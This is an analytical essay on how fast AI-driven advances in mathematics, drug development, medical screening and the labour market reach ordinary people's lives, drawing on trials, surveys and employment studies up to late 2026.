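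The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also has no immediate use, but for a different reason. Mathematicians had believed the hypothesis for decades and had written hundreds of papers about what would follow if it were true. The proof makes those conclusions certain, but anyone who wanted to act on them could have done so before. Engineers used the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, to design aircraft long before OpenAI's model proved that the equations' solutions can break down, and the proof doesn't help them design better wings.

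Some older mathematics took decades or centuries to reach practical use. Leonhard Euler published a result about remainders in 1763 that became the basis of RSA, an encryption method, in 1977. RSA began to protect web purchases in the 1990s. Claude Shannon applied George Boole's mid-19th-century algebra of logic to electrical switches in 1937. In 1917 Johann Radon worked out how to reconstruct an object from measurements along lines through it. In 1971 doctors first scanned a patient with a machine that relied on this kind of mathematics.

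These waits were not inevitable. James Cooley and John Tukey published their fast Fourier transform in 1965, and engineers took it up within a few years. It cut the work on a million data points by a factor of about 50,000, and people already had data to use it on. Famous cases are also a poor guide to the average, because people rarely tell stories about the many theorems that never found a use.

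AI may shorten some of the delays between a mathematical result and its use. Allan Cormack, who later shared a Nobel Prize for the CT scanner, reworked the mathematics because he didn't know Radon had already published it. With a model trained on most of the literature, he could have found Radon's paper in seconds. But Godfrey Hounsfield would still have had to build the machine, and hospitals would still have had to buy it and train people to read the scans. Attacks on cryptographic schemes don't involve these steps, since a thief can use a mathematical flaw the day someone finds it.

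### Mathematicians at work

Mathematicians saw their work change within weeks, while households noticed nothing. One of OpenAI's October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, the theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving it for as long as he had known her.

She read the proof that night. It seemed to her like the work of someone on psychedelics, and too badly written for anyone to get through without AI's help. When she asked GPT-6 Astra about one step, it assembled an answer from claims scattered across the paper. But she also imagined that mathematics could be "heavenly" for people with vision and creative ideas, because AI could help them check those ideas and carry them out.

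Other reactions were just as mixed. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer wrote that a favourite trick of his had appeared in two of OpenAI's proofs, on very different problems. "I am stunned," he added. Tim Santens expected the whole discipline to undergo "a massive transformation". Alpöge described his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as the loss of "a principal guiding light", though he also hoped for something far greater across science. Most of these comments were written within days of a shock, so they are better evidence about morale than about jobs or pay.

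The effect on training is more concrete. Supervisors used to give new physics students problems like those in *TheoPhysEval*, because working through one taught the literature and the methods and could lead to a first original result. Chandra and colleagues say that such problems no longer make suitable first projects unless everyone understands that they are only practice. A beginner can still learn from solving one, but doing so no longer shows an employer that she can do something a machine can't. They also worry that harder problems will take more computing, so theoretical physics would lose its old advantage of needing little money.

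Mathematics used to be short of proofs, but now it is short of people to check them. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* protested against a contest at Caltech for which Anthropic and OpenAI had offered $2 million in AI credits. It accused AI companies of racing to announce results and leaving mathematicians to verify, explain and sometimes discredit them without pay or recognition. Aaronson agreed that the companies should behave better but disagreed that they should leave open problems alone, since anyone has always been free to work on any problem in mathematics. Earlier in the year, 30 mathematicians had met at Harvard just to grade AI's answers to ten problems, and the answers to seven passed, Johnson reported in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*.

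Computers can do some of this checking, as they did with the Riemann proof, but only 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete proof in Lean. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the Lean versions stated the original problems correctly. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

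A valid proof can also teach no one anything. When AI disproved another old conjecture, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg imagined Moses coming down the mountain with a tablet that read "Cancer can be cured." "You want to learn something from the answer," he said, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Fields medalist Akshay Venkatesh told Quanta Magazine for *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that he fears mathematicians who lean on AI will lose the direct experience of understanding. If Chandra and colleagues are right that agents have poor taste in questions, the ability to choose what to work on is scarce too. But experts badly misjudged what AI could prove, so taste may not stay a human strength for long.

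### From theorems to other fields

Mathematics shows that superhuman science can coexist with unchanged routines, at least for some months and in a field whose products few people use directly. How far this extends depends partly on whether AI can repeat its success in other fields. Williams thinks the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, instead expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI itself.

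Both could be right, because a proof is easier to test than a wedding. A model practising proofs can have each one checked within minutes, at almost no cost and without human help. Engineers have to build a new turbine to be sure that it works, and a drug trial can last for years. By Yudkowsky's own criterion, AI should therefore advance more slowly in those fields than in mathematics, and Benjamin Jones expects the same of drug development.

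When a result does arrive in those fields, people are much more likely to feel it, because they use the new drug or the cheaper battery. A theorem about prime numbers changes nothing for a household, even after every mathematician has accepted it. The calm after the Riemann proof is therefore weak evidence about what would follow a comparable advance in medicine or engineering.

Persuasion is a worse case. A company can show a million people different versions of a message in the morning and know by the evening which one got the most people to buy or sign. It needs no laboratory and usually no permit, so the test is nearly as easy as checking a proof. The result would also be put to use immediately, because a message that persuades people has already changed what they do.

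## Medicine: how much of the wait for a treatment AI can remove

Dario Amodei predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could bring the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years of being built. He defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that each work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

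Amodei runs a company that sells AI, so like Altman he has a stake in his forecast. He wrote that the world would change a great deal even if AI sped up only biology. But patients benefit only when a discovery becomes a treatment, so superhuman biology could coexist with ordinary illness until then.

### What intelligence can't speed up

Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments can't start until earlier ones have finished. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have too few measurements to choose between theories. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly better than people do. Laws and habits, including the legal requirements for drug trials, also slow things down. The last limit is physical law.

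In biology, the first three limits make each other worse. The body's chemistry is so complex that an experiment rarely isolates a single cause. This leaves biologists with noisy data, and to get better data they have to run more experiments, which are slow.

Amodei thinks every limit except physical law weakens over time. AI might develop tests on cells that replace tests on live animals, or design instruments that collect missing data. It might also help governments simplify their rules for trials.

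Amodei bases his figure of 50 to 100 years on an estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. CRISPR, a method of editing genes, is one example. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few researchers tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. He is very sceptical that AI could achieve a century's progress in a single year, because some experiments and instruments need several attempts however clever the designer.

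The CRISPR delay is fair evidence that a better mind could have made the discovery sooner, but hindsight makes the delay look more avoidable than it was. A biologist in 1990 would have had to pick CRISPR out of thousands of other oddities in bacteria, and checking each one takes laboratory time.

The speedup also depends heavily on how much progress comes from something other than new tools. Suppose half of it does, and AI speeds up only the tools, by a factor of ten. If the two halves add up, biology advances 5.5 times as fast. If each half needs the other, the slower half is a weak link, and biology advances less than twice as fast. Amodei gets his larger figure by assuming that nearly everything else in medicine follows from the tools.

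### From a target to a pharmacy

A new drug usually starts with a target, often a protein involved in a disease. Researchers then look for a candidate, a molecule that acts on the target and is safe enough to try in people. This search usually takes three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*. Researchers then test the candidate's safety in animals before starting trials in people.

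The table shows the stages that follow. The sizes and lengths come from the FDA, the American drug regulator, as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The success rates, for 2014 to 2023, come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*

| Stage | Purpose | Length | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I (20–100 people) | Find a safe dose | Several months | 47% |
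| Phase II (up to several hundred patients) | Look for signs of benefit | Several months to 2 years | 28% |
| Phase III (300–3,000 patients) | Compare with a placebo or an existing drug | 1–4 years | 55% |
| Review | The regulator decides | Usually 6–12 months | 92% |

Multiplying the success rates gives 6.7%, so about 15 drugs have to enter trials for one to reach patients.

The longest times in the table add up to about eight years, but development usually takes longer. IQVIA (2026), a company that runs and studies clinical trials, put the median length of clinical development at 10 years in 2025. The median was 9.7 years in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024 (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Some of the extra time passes between trials, after a company finishes one phase and before it starts the next. These gaps grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).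 The increase in development time is weak evidence about AI's effect, because a drug that finished in 2025 had typically entered trials around 2015.

### If discovery took no time

Suppose a drug takes four years from target to candidate, one year of safety tests in animals, and ten years of trials and review. The total is 15 years, the upper limit given by Bilodeau (2026) in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* An AI that designed the perfect candidate in an afternoon would cut the wait to 11 years, which is still almost three-quarters of the original.

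Eleven years is also longer than the 5 to 10 years in Amodei's forecast. If powerful AI designed a drug on its first day and the trials ran at today's pace, the drug would arrive after that period ended. His prediction therefore requires much faster trials as well as faster discovery.

Failures can add even more time than discovery does. Imagine a disease for which two candidates fail in Phase II, each five years after its first human dose, before a third succeeds. Researchers learn something from each failure and only then look for a new target. The table gives the total wait in years.

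| | Discovery takes 4 years | Discovery takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| Two failures, then a success | 35 | 23 |
| Success at the first attempt | 15 | 11 |

In this example, instant discovery saves 12 years, and picking the right target first saves 20. In practice, several companies often test different ideas at once, so failures waste more money and less time than they do here. The example fits best where researchers don't understand the cause of a disease and each failure changes what they try next, as has often happened with Alzheimer's.

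### Trials of drugs designed with AI

No drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The fullest test so far is rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue stiffens the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. Rentosertib's developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes how the company went from target to candidate drug in roughly 18 months and then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy people.

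The next trial, a Phase IIa study, randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. Insilico Medicine (2026) reported that side effects were about equally common in all groups. The amount of air patients could breathe out after a full breath rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on the placebo.

This is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people. AJMC, a medical news service, gave the 95% confidence intervals as 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the highest dose and −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo. A rough calculation from these figures puts the difference between the groups at 119 millilitres, with an interval from slightly below zero to about 245, so chance could just about explain it. The quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive.

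Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is closer to approval. In its two main trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on a placebo. It also beat Sotyktu, an approved pill with the same target, in a direct comparison (Taylor, *Takeda's TYK2 inhibitor beats Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in phase 3 psoriasis showdown*, 2026). The FDA expects to decide in mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026).

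AI deserves less of the credit for zasocitinib. Its target was already well known, and Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered the drug, used physics simulations as well as machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Nimbus's head of research told PharmaVoice that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use".

A third drug, GB-0895, is an antibody for severe asthma that patients would inject only every six months. Its developer, Generate Biomedicines, used AI to make it bind more tightly and last longer in the body. Two Phase III trials, each planned for 786 people, began around the start of 2026, and results are due in late 2028 or early 2029.

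Other candidates have failed, including Verge Genomics' AI-identified drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, which got no further than an early trial (Bilodeau). Success rates across many drugs are better evidence than any single result. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that at small drug companies, 75% of programmes that used AI passed Phase I, far more than similar programmes without it. They did no better than the others in Phase II, and too few had finished Phase III to compare.

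The pattern makes sense because AI is good at designing molecules, and Phase I mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on biology that nobody fully understands. The sample was small. Most of the companies in it had used AI to design molecules for known targets, so their Phase II results can't show whether AI picks better targets.

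If 75% of drug candidates passed Phase I and success rates in later phases stayed the same, one approval would take between nine and ten candidates instead of 15. The world got 79 new drugs in 2025. With the higher Phase I rate, the same number of candidates would have produced about 126, but none of them would have arrived sooner.

### Do better drugs pass faster?

Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The average new cancer drug adds a few months of life, and researchers need a huge trial to measure such a small benefit.

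He is right about the statistics. A trial needs about 2,100 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the recovery rate from 50% to 55%. It would need only about a dozen in each to detect an effect as large as zasocitinib's. Yet one of zasocitinib's main trials enrolled 1,108 people, according to RTTNews, and the FDA's decision will come about seven years after Nimbus identified the compound.

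A drug's large benefit doesn't make its rare harms easier to find. If a side effect affects one user in a thousand, about 3,000 people have to take the drug before researchers can be 95% sure of seeing at least one case. Patients with a fatal disease may accept that uncertainty, but those with psoriasis, who already have other treatments, have much less reason to. Some harms appear only after years of use, and a bigger trial doesn't reveal them any sooner.

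As an example of speed, Amodei cites the COVID-19 vaccines, which he thinks regulators could have approved in about two months instead of nine. The vaccine trials could be quick partly because the virus was infecting so many people that researchers soon had enough cases to compare. Trials of drugs for slow diseases lack this advantage. His forecast of about a year per drug is most plausible for treatments that work dramatically and quickly on dangerous illnesses.

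### Where four years go

Rentosertib's final trial shows which delays AI might remove. Insilico gave its first patient a dose in September 2026 and plans to treat 320 people for a year each. The schedule in Proffitt (2026), *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, runs to a hoped-for approval in September 2030:

| Step | Months | Main cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit all the patients | 26 | Organisational |
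| Treat the last patient for a year | 12 | Biological |
| Analyse the results | 1 | Organisational |
| Prepare the application | 3 | Organisational and regulatory |
| Wait for the regulator's decision | 6 | Regulatory |

Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told Proffitt that the company's AI speeds up work until there is a candidate, "but after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic". Insilico found the target at the end of 2019, so patients will have waited almost 11 years if all goes well. If discovery had taken the usual three to five years, approval would come in 2032 at the earliest and perhaps in 2034.

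Recruitment takes more than half of the four years. Each of the trial's 47 hospitals needs to enrol only about seven patients, or one every four months, but the disease is uncommon, and candidates must be over 40 with a certain degree of lung damage. AI could search hospital records for people who qualify, and more hospitals could take part. If recruitment took six months, approval would come 20 months sooner without any change to the drug, the law or the year of treatment.

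Recruitment can go much faster. In 2020 Britain's RECOVERY trial tested the steroid dexamethasone on more than 6,000 hospital patients with COVID-19 and had an answer about three months after it began. Ordinary hospital staff enrolled patients with very little paperwork, the wards were full of people with the same disease, and the organisers only needed to count deaths within 28 days. Lung scarring takes longer to measure, so the year of treatment is much harder to shorten. Researchers would need an early sign, perhaps in the blood, that reliably predicts how the lungs will be a year later. AI might help find one, but proving that the sign works would itself take long trials.

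### Changing the rules

American, British and European authorities have all tried to shorten the process since 2025. In April 2025 the FDA announced plans to phase out animal tests for antibodies and some other drugs. In June it created vouchers for drugs that serve national priorities, and it aims to decide on those drugs within one or two months instead of ten to twelve. In February 2026 its leaders announced that one main trial, instead of two, would normally be enough for approval.

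Britain's new clinical trial regulations took effect in April 2026 and put into law a single application to both the regulator and an ethics committee. The government had also set a target of cutting the time to set up a trial from more than 250 days to 150. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would speed up approval of trials run in several member states.

These savings are useful but modest. If a drug needs three trials in a row and each starts 100 days earlier, patients get it about ten months sooner. A faster decision under the American vouchers saves roughly another nine or ten months. If a drug somehow got both, a 15-year wait would shrink by a little over a year and a half. Requiring one main trial instead of two takes less money and fewer volunteers, but it saves less time because companies usually run the two side by side.

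The case for going further is that patients die while they wait. At least half of the people diagnosed with pulmonary fibrosis in September 2026 will probably be dead by September 2030, when Insilico hopes to sell its drug, rentosertib. If it works as well as the small trial suggests, most of the delay will have harmed them.

The case against going further is that most drugs that look promising fail. According to Norstella, only 14% of drugs that pass Phase I are eventually approved. If regulators approved drugs right after Phase I, patients would get about six drugs that would later have failed for every one that would have succeeded. Companies drop some of those drugs for commercial reasons, but many don't work. The FDA took a related risk in 2021, when it approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm because the drug removed protein deposits from the brain, although the evidence that it slowed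 the disease was contradictory. The manufacturer abandoned Aduhelm in 2024.

AI could strengthen the case for earlier approval by making early results more trustworthy. But even if it doubled the Phase II success rate, approving drugs after Phase I would release between two and three failures for each success. So far, AI hasn't raised the Phase II rate.

### A trial of AI in breast screening

AI can also improve medicine without a new drug. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms (breast X-rays) read either by two radiologists, the usual method there, or with AI support. In the AI group, the AI scored each scan for risk. One radiologist then read most of the scans, two read those with the highest scores, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them.

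Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. In the interim results, AI had cut the number of readings by 44%. Women in the AI group also had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, but the difference was not statistically significant.

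That last number matters most to patients. Screening can find small tumours that would never have caused harm, so a higher detection rate alone doesn't prove a benefit. Fewer cancers between screenings would suggest that radiologists had caught dangerous tumours earlier. The trial can't confirm this, and it wasn't designed to show whether fewer women die. Biology also slowed the evaluation of the software. The last women joined in December 2022, and the researchers then had to wait about two years to see which of them developed cancer before the next screening.

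Some health services had already adopted the method. The region around Copenhagen began using AI in breast screening in 2021, and several Swedish regions and German screening centres have used it too. England has been more cautious, and in February 2025 the British government announced its own trial with nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites. The software runs on scans that hospitals already take, so no physical obstacle explains the difference. Health services have to decide who is responsible for a missed cancer, fit the software into their computer systems and make sure it works on their own patients.

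A woman who goes for screening would hardly notice any of this. She has the same appointment and X-ray, but a few women learn of a cancer earlier than they otherwise would have. The radiologist's day changes more, and where radiologists are scarce, the saved hours can go to other patients.

### When people would notice

A drug that reaches pharmacies in 2035 after the median ten years of trials was first given to a person in about 2025. The new medicines available when the woman who sleeps from 2025 to 2035 wakes up would mostly be ones that were already in trials when she fell asleep. If AI could instantly discover far better drugs starting in 2027, but trials took as long as they do today, those drugs would arrive around 2038.

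Once a good drug exists, medicine tends to adopt it quickly, as Amodei points out. The FDA approved semaglutide for weight loss in June 2021. In a poll by the health research group KFF three years later, one in eight American adults said they had taken it or a similar drug. Someone whose psoriasis clears in 16 weeks notices at once, but a healthy person can't feel the illness that a preventive drug spared her. If a pill taken at 60 prevented Alzheimer's, most of the benefit would appear after 75, when families would be spared years of caring for a parent.

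Even enormous medical progress could leave most people's routines unchanged for some time. Eliminating cancer would add only about three years to average life expectancy, because the people saved would later die of something else. Amodei thinks cancer deaths could fall by 95% or more, partly because death rates are already falling by about 2% a year. At that pace, they would fall by 87% in a century and take almost 150 years to fall by 95%, so AI would have to do somewhat more than compress a century of progress at the current rate.

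Amodei's most radical forecast is that lifespans could double to about 150 years. Nobody could confirm this within a decade by watching people live that long, so researchers would have to rely on measurements of ageing that they don't yet trust. He expects such gains to rescue America's public pensions and health insurance, because the ratio of working-age to retired people would change drastically. That works only if people retire much later. Someone who works from 22 to 67 and dies at 80 spends 45 of 58 adult years at work. To keep the same proportion, a person who lived to 150 would have to work until about 121. Governments would need to rewrite pension rules decades before anyone reached that age, as soon as they believed people would live that long.

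## Work, output and the use of time: what the statistics show

If a program can draft a contract or answer a customer, a firm can start using it the same week, without a clinical trial. Jobs and working hours could therefore change long before medicine does. ChatGPT had been available for four years by December 2026, and the statistics for those years show little change for most workers, but young people looking for their first office job may be doing much worse.

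### A day in 2025

The best record of American routines is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), in which people report by telephone what they did the previous day, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m., and for how long. About 6,100 people described a day in 2025. Full-time employees worked 8.1 hours on the days they worked. People spent about two hours a day on cooking, cleaning and other household tasks, and 5.2 hours on leisure, half of it watching television.

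Some of these habits had shifted since 2015. Time spent on games and leisure computing rose from 25 minutes a day to 37. Socialising fell from 41 minutes to 35, and the share of people who socialised on a given day dropped from 38% to 30%. The share of workers who did some work at home rose from about 24% to 35%, mostly because of the pandemic. If the woman who sleeps from 2025 to 2035 woke to changes no larger than these, we could not say that AI had altered routines more than an ordinary decade does.

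The survey would miss some changes altogether, because people could keep the same hours while almost everything they did in those hours changed. It records an hour of report-writing as an hour of work, whether the employee writes the report or checks one that AI wrote. It would count a long conversation with a chatbot as leisure computing, which also includes board games and social media, and would not show it separately.

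The survey's results are also published with a delay. The newest diaries are from December 2025, and the Bureau publishes each year's results during the following year, so the first diaries from 2026 should appear in 2027. The federal government shutdown also stopped all interviews from 1 October to 12 November 2025.

### How many people use AI, and how often

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve's annual household survey asked about AI at work for the first time. It found that one worker in four had used generative AI on the job, and that people with graduate degrees were more than four times as likely to use it as people with only a high school diploma (The Washington Times, 2026). *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that other surveys put the share of workers close to half. The share depends a lot on whether a survey counts someone who tried a chatbot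 once.

Danish workers in occupations suited to chatbots used them more where employers encouraged it, but even there most did not use them every day. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 people in late 2024, in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, such as accounting, law, teaching and software development. Where employers had done nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had used one at work and 7% did so daily. Where employers encouraged their use, supplied a company version and trained people, the shares were 93% and 28%.

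Many other workers have little use for AI. Digital Applied (2026) summarises a study by Anthropic's economists of the tasks people give to Claude. For about 30% of workers, including cooks, mechanics and lifeguards, Claude was doing practically none of the tasks in their jobs.

Personal agents could affect people outside the office too. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts that the user connects. Fortune reported that OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for its more expensive subscriptions and on 2 December opened them to people paying $20 a month. Meta has a rival called Muse. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*.

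That is fast, but it is less than 3% of the two countries' population, and many people who open an account hardly use it. Agents can also take over only part of the work at home, since they can order nappies but can't change them. Adults who live with a child under six spend 2.3 hours a day on childcare as their main activity, and women in this group spend 1.3 hours a day on physical care such as bathing and feeding.

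### The job market at the end of 2026

American unemployment was 4% in November 2026, and Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) reports that average hourly pay was 3% higher than a year earlier. But Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) reports that the number of jobs fell by 6,000, when economists had expected a gain of 86,000. Unemployment still fell because 178,000 people left the labour force, and the official rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work.

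One month of job figures is weak evidence. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that in the same release, the government cut its estimates for September and October by 78,000 jobs, 13 times November's loss. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that job growth had averaged 47,000 a month over three months, which he said was enough to keep unemployment from rising with almost no net immigration. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation, and none of this looks like mass displacement by AI.

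In a YouGov survey in July and August 2026, about 3% of 1,250 American workers said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% linked a promotion to it, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). If the sample is representative, that 3% is about five million workers nationwide. That many people could lose jobs over this period without a visible jump in unemployment, because American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month and most find other work.

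People don't always know why they lost a job, so the true figure could be higher or lower. More importantly, the survey misses jobs that companies decided not to advertise, because the graduates who might have taken them can't report losing them.

### Young people in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for those missing jobs in payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for many American employers. They followed a fixed set of firms, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or help with.

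Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by 10% in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 instead of 110, from a starting level of 100). The shortfall was 15% a year earlier. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

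Firms did this mainly by hiring fewer young people. They did not dismiss more of them, and young workers left exposed jobs at a lower rate than before. A junior programmer who had started in 2022 was fairly safe, but 2025 graduates found fewer openings. Base pay hardly differed between exposed and other occupations, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

The obvious rival explanation is interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Other candidates are remote work, which may make firms less willing to train beginners, and the pandemic's damage to education. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed and adjusted for each of these explanations.

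| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference, but the measure of sensitivity to them dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not capture how expensive borrowing affected office jobs in 2022. Adjusting for education halves the gap, and in the last two rows chance could explain what remains. The lower figure is better if graduates' job prospects worsened for some reason other than AI. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect.

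Exposed occupations boomed in 2020, and their position relative to other occupations has since fallen by about 30 points. About 13 of those points only reversed the boom. The other 17 came after November 2022 and took exposed occupations below their pre-pandemic position, which a return to normal can't explain.

The second doubt is more serious. ADP's payroll records show a gap of 13.2 points between 2022 and 2024, but the American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a gap of only 2.2 points, small enough to be chance. The ADP sample has too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the country, so some of the missing beginners may be working for small companies.

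The best evidence that AI is involved in the fall in youth employment comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies requests to Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Youth employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, but not in those where they mostly work with the model. Interest rates would not obviously cause that difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still call their results early indicators and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

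### Firms that adopted AI and firms that didn't

Exposure is only a guess about where people could use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard used a survey to find out who did use it, and linked the answers to Danish government records of everyone's earnings, hours and occupation. They then compared changes in pay and hours after November 2022 between people who had adopted chatbots and similar people who had not, a method called difference-in-differences.

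The study found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours after two years, with estimates precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 2% in either direction. The result held for people who used chatbots every day, for those who reported large productivity gains, and in each of the 11 occupations.

Danish employers, like those in the United States, had begun to employ fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI. But the decline was not concentrated in firms that encouraged chatbot use, where it should have been largest if AI had been doing beginners' work.

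This is the strongest argument against blaming AI for the drop in youth employment, but it doesn't rule AI out as a cause. A firm can hold back on hiring because its managers expect AI to do the work next year, even if nobody there uses it yet. It can also lose customers to a rival that has adopted AI. Both would reduce hiring at firms without chatbots, so comparing them with firms that have chatbots would not reveal the effect. The records also end in December 2024, so they are weak evidence about the effects of AI agents that can work for hours by themselves.

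Danish workers who used chatbots were more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. Too few people switched to raise the average.

### Why the studies disagree

In the summer of 2026 several business leaders expected that year's graduates to have unusual trouble finding work. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) tested this using the government's monthly household survey. It compared unemployment in June, July and August with the same months in the four previous years, among people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment had not jumped. It also had not risen significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees, even when the measure included people who wanted a job but were not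 actively searching.

Yet *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper from the same month, reports that new graduates from the most exposed subjects were 5 percentage points less likely to be employed at first and earned 13% less. It attributes part of the lost pay to graduates moving into lower-paying sectors.

The two findings can both be true. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop is employed, so she doesn't raise the unemployment rate, but she earns less than she would have as a programmer. This also explains why wages changed little in the payroll study. It measured the pay of people who had got exposed jobs, while the Census study followed graduates into whatever jobs they took. Fairlie and Wu also combined all subjects, which dilutes any effect limited to a few of them.

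*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), by researchers at the investment firm Apollo, found almost the reverse of the Stanford team's pattern. It compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth where people used AI most, but no effect on employment. The decline was 24.3% among service workers, and there was no significant effect among top earners. Low-paid workers had won unusually large raises when employers were short of staff after the pandemic, so the end of those raises may explain some of the decline.

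| Study | Data run to | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | June 2026 | More and less exposed occupations, by age | Fewer young workers, similar base pay |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | December 2024 | Adopters and non-adopters within 11 occupations | No effect on pay or hours |
| Fairlie and Wu | August 2026 | Recent graduates and other groups | No jump in unemployment |
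| Edlich and Slok | 2025 | Occupations with more and less AI use | Slower wage growth, same employment |

The Budget Lab at Yale University has examined whether the mix of occupations in the US is changing unusually fast, as it should be if AI were automating jobs on a large scale. Its researchers wrote for Brookings in 2025 that the labour market had been broadly stable in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release. The Lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 still found no clear link between AI and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

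A measure of the whole workforce can easily miss changes among young workers. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. Even the full 19% shortfall would therefore remove only about 1% of all jobs. The Yale result rules out rapid change across the economy, but it is consistent with a few bad years for people starting work.

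Together, the studies make it likely that young people in some office occupations have fewer openings than they would have had in the 2022 job market. It is still uncertain how much of this is due to AI. The studies also make it very unlikely that AI had pushed large numbers of experienced workers out of their jobs by mid-2026.

### Trials with programmers

A controlled trial separates the effect of AI from other causes because chance decides when AI is used. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years (quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*). METR randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI. When it was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7.

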